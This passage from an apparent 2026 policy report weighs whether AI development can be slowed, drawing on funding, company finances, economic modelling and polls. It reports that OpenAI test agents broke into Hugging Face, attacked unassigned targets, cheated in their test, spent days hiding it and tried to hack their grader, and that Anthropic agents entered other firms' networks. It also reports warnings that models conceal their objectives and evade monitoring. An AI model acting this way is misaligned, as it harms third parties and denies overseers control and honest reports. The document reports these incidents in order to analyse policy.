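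The United States would give up less under Open Global Investment. It would keep the companies, the tax revenue and the right to regulate, so it could accept those terms even when it is ahead. But its rivals would gain less for the same reason. Bostrom says the chance to buy shares would certainly not make rivals abandon their own projects at present, though it might make those projects less urgent.

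Forethought itself has become less confident that an international project is desirable. It now thinks that recursive self-improvement is more likely to be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe. It still recommends working out the project's details now, in case an event suddenly changes what politicians are willing to do.

### What governments have paid for

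The European Future AI Lab is the closest thing to a CERN for AI that has government funding. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have agreed to set it up as a public-private laboratory to work on frontier models. It has initial funding of just over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

The EU has larger plans for computing power. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reported that the EU and its member states aimed to provide over €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. However, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed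 and that the chips would still be American.

Two other European programmes have narrower aims. EuroHPC's Jupiter is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second machine of the same class should follow in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* reports that the European Commission has also chosen a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages.

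These sums are small next to what one large company spends. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said the company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. The €10 billion of planned public money is worth $11.4 billion, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), or about a seventh of Microsoft's figure. The new laboratory's initial funding is about a seventieth of Microsoft's figure at the same exchange rate. Even the full CERN for AI would cost about $11–13 billion a year. Juijn and colleagues set its budget to match the leading companies' computing power by 2026. In their detailed estimate, €13 billion of the €31.5 billion total would go on some 200,000 advanced chips, which Petropoulos and colleagues expect to last about four years.

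None of these European bodies has announced superintelligence as its goal. The gigafactories and EuroHPC provide computing power, and the Domyn group is building a multilingual model. The European Future AI Lab comes closest because it will work on frontier models, but its purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers.

European governments are mostly under pressure to move faster on AI. An EU envoy says that *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (Euronews, 2026). Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (2026) reports that a group of experts, including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. The group's *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) is an independent proposal with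 no government funding. Europe could supervise what it builds with its own money, but so far it is spending that money to catch up, which gives it no power to slow the leading companies.

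## What investors and companies would lose by waiting: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

European governments have so far committed a few billion euros to catching up in AI. Anthropic, one of the companies they hope to catch, raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. The offering valued it at $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). A day after trading began, the total raised was $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

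At that valuation, a delay that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost shareholders $150 billion. A government that took a stake in the company would bear part of that loss.

### The accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed to 47 per cent, from 144 per cent the quarter before, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed short-term contracts for computing power, which cost significantly more than long ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put spending on these contracts at $5 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes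 that investors can convert into shares.

OpenAI has lower revenue and much larger operating losses than Anthropic. Landymore reports that OpenAI's sales grew by about 50 per cent in the third quarter but hardly at all in October and November. Insiders blamed the slowdown on the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) gives OpenAI's cash holdings and computing commitments.

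| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter | About $50 billion a year, at November's rate |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Money available, end of September | $146.6 billion, including a credit line | More than $130 billion in cash |
| Future commitments | $895 billion, mostly for computing | About $750 billion for computing by the end of the decade |

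Neither company would run out of money during a short pause, but their commitments are a bigger problem. Anthropic could cover operating expenses at their third-quarter level for two years with no revenue, and OpenAI could sustain losses at their third-quarter level for slightly longer.

### Why a delay is expensive

A company that signs a long contract for computing power generally owes the money whether or not its sales grow. If, for illustration, Anthropic had to pay its $895 billion in equal parts over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Its revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year, and two more quarters of 47 per cent growth would raise that to $147 billion. Anthropic can therefore afford its contracts if it keeps growing, but would struggle to pay them if growth stopped. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*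 (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments.

A brief halt to training would not necessarily waste Anthropic's computers, because the company could use them to serve customers and buy less short-term capacity, which is expensive. The halt would become a problem later, when new data centres opened and Anthropic had no better model to sell.

The revenue a company loses to a delay depends on how fast it is growing. As an illustration, suppose Anthropic's revenue starts at $17 billion a quarter, and a delay holds it there for one quarter before growth resumes. Every later quarter's revenue then arrives three months late. Over the next four quarters, the company gains an extra quarter at $17 billion but loses the highest-revenue quarter it would otherwise have reached, so the delay costs it the difference between the two.

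- If revenue would have grown by 47 per cent a quarter, the best quarter would have brought in $79 billion, so the delay costs about $62 billion.
- If it would have grown by 20 per cent a quarter, the best quarter would have brought in $35 billion, so the delay costs about $18 billion.

The lower figure is probably the better guide, because growth of 47 per cent a quarter would multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year.

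Both figures are based on the assumption that slower development would stop growth entirely, which may well be false. Businesses are still finding uses for the models they already have, and a company can sign up new customers without a new model. OpenAI's experience in the autumn also shows that a new model does not guarantee growth. Both figures are for lost revenue, and lost profit would be smaller to the extent that costs also fell.

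The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out customers who move to a competitor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter partly because its models were less useful in practice than its rivals'. OpenAI's growth sped up in the same quarter, but a few months later it had the weaker model. Prices also fall quickly. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

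So a company that waited alone could expect to lose business within months, as the pessimists say, but it might win that business back. Anthropic had a poor quarter by its own standards and still completed the largest share offering in history. A rule that held back every developer would remove most of the risk of losing business to competitors, but companies would still have to pay for their data centres. Even companies that want a common rule therefore have reason to ask for a short delay, or for the government to share the cost.

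### A vast market and a possible catastrophe

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The public version devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). That part is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

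Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they were safe might decline. It also relies on those models for a growing share of its safety research. The political risks include nationalisation.

Investors bought the shares anyway, which is understandable. Lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. Investors who expect a global catastrophe also have no financial reason to avoid Anthropic, because all their other investments would fail too. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to the risk of extinction, and they put little pressure on a company to reduce it.

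The prospectus also shows why Anthropic would be reluctant to wait. According to Mowshowitz, the company's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for frontier development to slow down (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). But as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic promises to accept embedded evaluators on its own and will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

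On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had to work out "what is going to be required for safety and alignment". *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that he did not blame the markets. By the end of the month, he said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

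Altman may have been sincere. OpenAI's sales were growing fast that quarter, so it had a good case to make to investors, although its losses would have looked bad next to Anthropic's. But he postponed a sale of shares, which does not slow research. Private investors learn less about their risks from public filings than public shareholders do and cannot sell as easily, but they want a return just as much.

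Investors also became harder to persuade. By early November OpenAI had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), and now hoped to raise up to $20 billion in total. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) attributes the cut to a sell-off in AI shares and worry about the industry's enormous spending. Investors who fear that a company has spent too much want to see revenue soon, which makes a delay harder to accept.

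### Does safety protect revenue?

Some people in the industry deny that safety and profit conflict. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at the White House in September, "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, a careful company earns more in the long run, because a company that releases a dangerous model will lose customers, face lawsuits and provoke harsh regulation.

The best evidence for this came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its shares rose sharply on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They had fallen more than 10 per cent on their second day of trading, during a wider sell-off in AI shares.

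This counts against the view that investors will punish every delay, but it is one event, and there are other explanations. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic's unreleased models were extremely capable. More importantly, the pause covered only general release. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and using stronger ones for its own research, so its investors gave up little. They might react very differently to a halt in training.

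Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also some evidence for this. After the company refused the Pentagon's demands in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Yet its revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the refusal. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but the refusal did not ruin the company.

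OpenAI's case is less clear. In late September the *New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing at about the same time, but insiders blamed the new model's poor reception. If they are right, customers care more about a model's quality than about its maker's safety record.

Safety probably protects a developer's revenue when a failure would soon hurt its customers, for example by leaking a bank's data. The argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because they would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the developer, and the developer earns nothing extra by preventing one.

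### Trusts, public benefit companies and insurers

Anthropic's founders expected pressure from investors and designed the company to resist it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

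Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. People who bought shares in November can therefore be outvoted on almost everything. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share pays anything. Mowshowitz points out, however, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and most of them presumably own ordinary shares too.

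These arrangements allow the company to wait but do not require it to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so members of the public who fear its products cannot. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's duty to humanity. Any such discount did not prevent a record offering.

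There is no clear public case of such a structure forcing an AI company to wait. The release pause of November 2026 comes closest, but Amodei announced it himself, and the founders had enough votes to ignore unhappy shareholders. The trust may have had no part in it. Anthropic also faced growing criticism at the time from former close allies who worked on AI safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the split as acrimonious.

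The hardest test of such a structure came in November 2023 at OpenAI, where a non-profit board with no duty to maximise profits controlled the company. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom were about to sell shares, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the board left. The test was indirect, because the board had not asked for a pause in development, but the board had full legal power and could not use it against the staff and investors together.

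In 1957, a lack of insurance made nuclear reactor companies hesitate when their regulator had not, until Congress capped their liability. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, but it has kept operating. Insurers could delay AI companies only if a law required them to have cover before training or releasing a model, and if Congress did not cap their liability as it did for reactor companies.

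### What everyone else would lose

A delay also costs people who own no AI shares, because they wait longer for cheaper goods and better medicine. The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University compared this cost with the risk of extinction in a 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to use AI before stopping for good. While AI is in use, consumption grows at a rate *g*, but each year also brings a risk *δ* that humanity dies out. Society chooses *T* to maximise

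e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

The first part is the chance of surviving *T* years. The second is the wellbeing, *u*, that people get from consumption that started at *c*₀ and grew for *T* years. Society should continue as long as *g*/*δ* is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about six for Americans today, based on what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death.

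If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, *g*/*δ* is ten, so society should start. When it should stop depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| *γ* | Years of using AI | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
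|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Depending on *γ*, the same growth and annual risk can therefore justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or almost none. As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable to them than more goods, and this happens much sooner when *γ* is higher. If *γ* is above 1, even unlimited wealth has a limited value. With the numbers above and a *γ* of 2, a society offered infinite consumption immediately should accept a risk of at most one in seven. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not start at all, whatever *γ* is.

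Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases. People who expected AI to extend their lives considerably would accept a much higher risk, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. Bostrom and his colleagues made a similar point about people who hope superintelligence will arrive in time to save them.

The simple model treats the risk as fixed, so it leaves out safety research, the main reason for a delay. But its numbers imply that, at today's level of consumption, losing one year of 10 per cent growth is about as bad as a 1.7 per cent risk of extinction (10 per cent divided by six). A year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the total risk by more than 1.7 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a year of safety research would do that, and people who disagree about it will disagree about waiting even if they share all of Jones's other assumptions.

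The model also assumes that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. Hibbard expected the gains to go mainly to the machines' owners, while the risk of extinction is the same for everyone. For someone whose consumption would grow by only 2 per cent a year, a year's wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by as little as a third of one per cent.

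## Public alarm in 2026: what set it off and what people asked for

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems might threaten human survival, and 77 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. These results support the argument that public alarm will delay superintelligence, but that argument also requires the alarm to last and people to want something that a government can turn into a rule.

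### Two kinds of success

The first AI success to cause alarm in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic kept it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. As with the gene-splicing experiments of 1973, people began to worry before it had hurt anyone. People were concerned about what others might do once they gained the same ability.

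AI's most famous mathematical successes came in October and November, when AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Nearly all the year's polls on AI predate these proofs, so they can't show whether the proofs alarmed anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, later described the incident to a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his figures.

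OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had also found ways to cheat in the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

Anthropic had similar trouble. Its agents reportedly got into three other firms' networks during security tests, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. She also cites a Reuters report that monitoring systems were off during some of OpenAI's earlier tests.

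The Hugging Face incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden, it harmed one company, and it showed that many others could be harmed. But unlike an oil spill on a beach, it left nothing for people to see, and the public depended on OpenAI to learn of it. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, warned that many such incidents may never become public.

The incident is also hard to classify as simply a failure. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but they could do so much damage only because they were so capable. Any incident of this kind will frighten people for both reasons.

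### A resignation and a hearing

The first response from Congress came on 10 August, when 29 House Democrats sent a letter to OpenAI and 22 sent one to Anthropic, asking how the agents had escaped and who had been watching them.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Two days later Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggested that lawmakers were partly reacting to Coxon. OpenAI replied that it had investigated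 the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report.

The subcommittee Hawley chairs held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said AI companies might have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He also said some models already reasoned in ways people could not fully follow, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor them. "These are our warning shots," he told the senators.

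The speakers wanted different things:

- Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems caused.
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested strict liability, which applies even if nobody was careless, for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure.
- Hobbhahn asked for independent tests throughout a model's development, and for humans to keep the ability to inspect its reasoning.

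Two senators, one from each party, feared that slowing down would help China. A third, Ruben Gallego, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let rogue AI agents operate freely.

The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in California. It sought an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged the government to look for systemic failures and prepare to regulate. Of all these proposals, only Hobbhahn's tests would involve outsiders before a model was finished, and he did not ask for the testers to have the power to stop development.

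### The September polls

Four national polls appeared around this time. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about what AI would do for science.

A poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September found that worry about AI was rising quickly, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Among Democrats, 53 per cent called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

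The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans), and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said so about competition with China.

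In Quinnipiac's poll of 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about human survival, about half of them "very" and half "somewhat" concerned. Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47 per cent chose to slow down.

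### What had changed since 2025

Some pollsters had asked the same questions before. Quinnipiac's earlier results come from Quinnipiac University (2026), Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). The last two rows of the table come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

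| Share of Americans who | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more harm than good from AI in their daily lives | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Expect more harm than good from AI in education | 54% (April) | 64% (March) |
| Think AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April) | 70% (March) |
| Fear AI will make their own job obsolete | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |
| Think the government does too little to regulate AI | 69% (April) | 74% (March) |
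| Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December) | 66% (October) |
| Put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

Americans' view of AI had turned more negative by March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the first break-in by OpenAI's agents. Between March and September, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed.

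Answers about the pace of AI look similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent held that view in February. The share was 71 per cent in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 per cent in September, according to AP-NORC. The pollsters worded the question differently, and Pew let people say they were not sure, so small differences mean little. But if the July incident had changed many minds about the pace of AI, the September figure should have been higher.

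The public's sense of urgency grew later. The share of people who put AI among their top five issues rose only four points in the eight months to August, then ten points in the next two months.

### Jobs, accidents or ability?

The early change in opinion probably had a lot to do with jobs. Among the questions that Quinnipiac repeated, answers to the one about job opportunities changed most, by 14 points. In March, CBS News (2026) found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. In May, most Americans, young and old, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own.

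Fear of unemployment seems to have been enough to start the political debate that Hibbard expected unemployment itself to start. The evidence for his other trigger, everyday experience with AI, is mixed. Navigator found that 26 per cent of frequent users of AI were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58 per cent of people who rarely or never used it. This may be because using AI makes people less anxious, or because less anxious people use it more. Yet 62 per cent of frequent users wanted more regulation, nearly the same share as in the whole population.

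Opposition to data centres is more local. In March, 65 per cent of Americans opposed building one for AI in their community, mainly because of electricity costs and water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). This opposition can become policy quickly, because a town may be able to refuse a building permit without waiting for Congress, much as Cambridge could restrict laboratories in 1976. Refusals might slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but a company can build elsewhere, and refusing a permit gives a town no information about the models the company is training.

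Jobs and electricity bills had worried people for months, so something else must explain the sudden urgency in September. The Hugging Face incident must have contributed, but OpenAI had disclosed it in July, and AI was still a top-five issue for only 11 per cent of people in August. The rise was fastest around the time of Coxon's resignation and the Senate investigation, when the heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. These events came so close together that monthly polls can't separate their effects.

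In each case, people with inside knowledge said the danger was real. The alarm over recombinant DNA had also started with insiders. Evidence from Britain gives some support to the idea that insiders' warnings set off the alarm. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings, although the break-in and the congressional inquiries were American.

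So the claim that successes alone will alarm people is only partly right. AI's steadily growing ability to do paid work turned opinion against it without any accident, but a single spectacular success, Mythos Preview, barely changed the polls. A capability seems to worry the public more once it gets out of its owner's control, or once an insider says it might.

The autumn's proofs are a harder test of the claim. Few people's jobs depend on solving famous conjectures, and scientific progress is what Americans like most about AI. In a Navigator poll, 50 per cent picked AI's effects on health and science as one of the two things that made them most hopeful. A startling proof could still worry someone who sees it as a step towards superintelligence, but most voters would need an expert to explain the connection.

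Fear of human extinction may have grown much faster over the summer than these figures suggest. Quinnipiac's question about more harm than good concerns daily life, and a person can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that anger about AI also grew, from 19 per cent of Americans in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August.

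Even in September, more people were concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent in a Quinnipiac poll) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). The distinction matters for supervision because a rule against dangerous releases would help against criminals, but agents can escape from a company without being released, as OpenAI's did during a test.

### Slower, by whatever means

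Most Americans agree that AI should develop more slowly, but their support for a particular measure depends heavily on how a pollster describes it. In 2025 just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on the technology. A year later only 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose the option to stop. This doesn't necessarily mean that support for a pause fell, because Quinnipiac also offered "slow down", and many people who will accept a pause when it is the only option evidently prefer something milder.

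The word "government" may also put people off. In a poll reported in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 2,000 adults chose between faster progress and "more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress". Fifty-four per cent chose oversight, 23 per cent chose speed and 23 per cent were unsure. Support for independent safety standards was much higher in September 2026, at 86 per cent, even though that question also involved slower progress. The year between the polls and the unsure respondents in the first explain some of the difference, but other polls also show that people trust independent experts more than officials.

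Navigator let Americans choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Forty-eight per cent chose independent experts from outside government and industry. Even with up to three choices, only 33 per cent chose a new federal agency. An international organisation and the AI companies themselves were each chosen by 21 per cent, and 17 per cent trusted none of those listed.

Coordinating AI rules with other countries could remove much of the penalty for waiting, but American voters are almost evenly split on it. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate and 49 per cent preferred it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

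Some proposals have broad support. In a June poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. They also thought companies should build the most powerful systems only if people could shut those systems down. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Quinnipiac, which does not, found even stronger support for standards.

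None of these questions told respondents what they may lose if development slows, such as money in their pension fund or earlier access to a new medicine. In Downs's theory, public concern falls when people see what a solution would require them to give up. The closest a pollster came to raising this was in December 2025, when voters chose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten still preferred caution. That is good evidence that concern about foreign rivals does not make the public want to hurry, but it doesn't show how people would react to losing money.

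### Would people want the government to build it?

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans whether their government should build superintelligence itself, or own the company that does. The Future of Life Institute came closest with a 2025 survey, in which nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. When asked who should decide whether to develop expert-level and superhuman AI, respondents' top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth.

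These answers favour licensing by an expert regulator over a single national project. Someone who wants scientists and regulators to decide does not necessarily want the Pentagon or the Energy Department to own the data centre. Trust in politicians is also low. In AP-NORC's poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and he would control a national project.

Trust in the companies is even lower. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The public might therefore support a president who wanted to take AI away from these companies, particularly after a serious accident. But nobody can be confident of that until pollsters ask the question and specify the cost and who would be in charge.

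### Why politicians could ignore it

Judging by these polls, politicians would gain little by acting, because voters who want AI to slow down will usually still vote on the cost of living. By October, AI had become a top-five issue for 21 per cent of Americans, about the same as crime or taxes. But 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 per cent jobs and the economy, and 41 per cent health care.

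A survey of voters in the midterm elections of 3 November points the same way. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten thought the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI, though some voters who chose the economy may have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs.

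Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. Twenty-three per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party would do a good job. A party that passed a strict law would risk angering investors and could not count on gaining many votes from people who distrust the party.

AI also shows signs of becoming a partisan issue. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. But by September 2026 Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast. Majorities in both parties still think so, which means a bipartisan law remains possible, but passing one will get harder if the gap grows.

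Pollsters have published little about AI since October, so it is unclear how much of September's alarm remains. The low opinion of AI that people had formed by March will probably last, because it grew out of worries about work, and no event is likely to settle those worries soon. The urgency is much newer. It grew within about two months and could fade as quickly if no further incident or warning keeps AI in the news.

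## Rival AI companies call for a slower pace, September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, the company's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. All four leaders now said they wanted to slow down, although pessimists had expected developers to refuse because any company that waited would lose. It was still unclear whether the companies could slow down together.

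### Amodei's two reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that two things had convinced him, one of which was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

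The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and other companies had experienced milder incidents, so he thought every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

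Amodei had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive people or hack computers to any significant degree. He compared using them to study alignment, the problem of making AI reliably act as its developers intend, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were well worth studying. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk.

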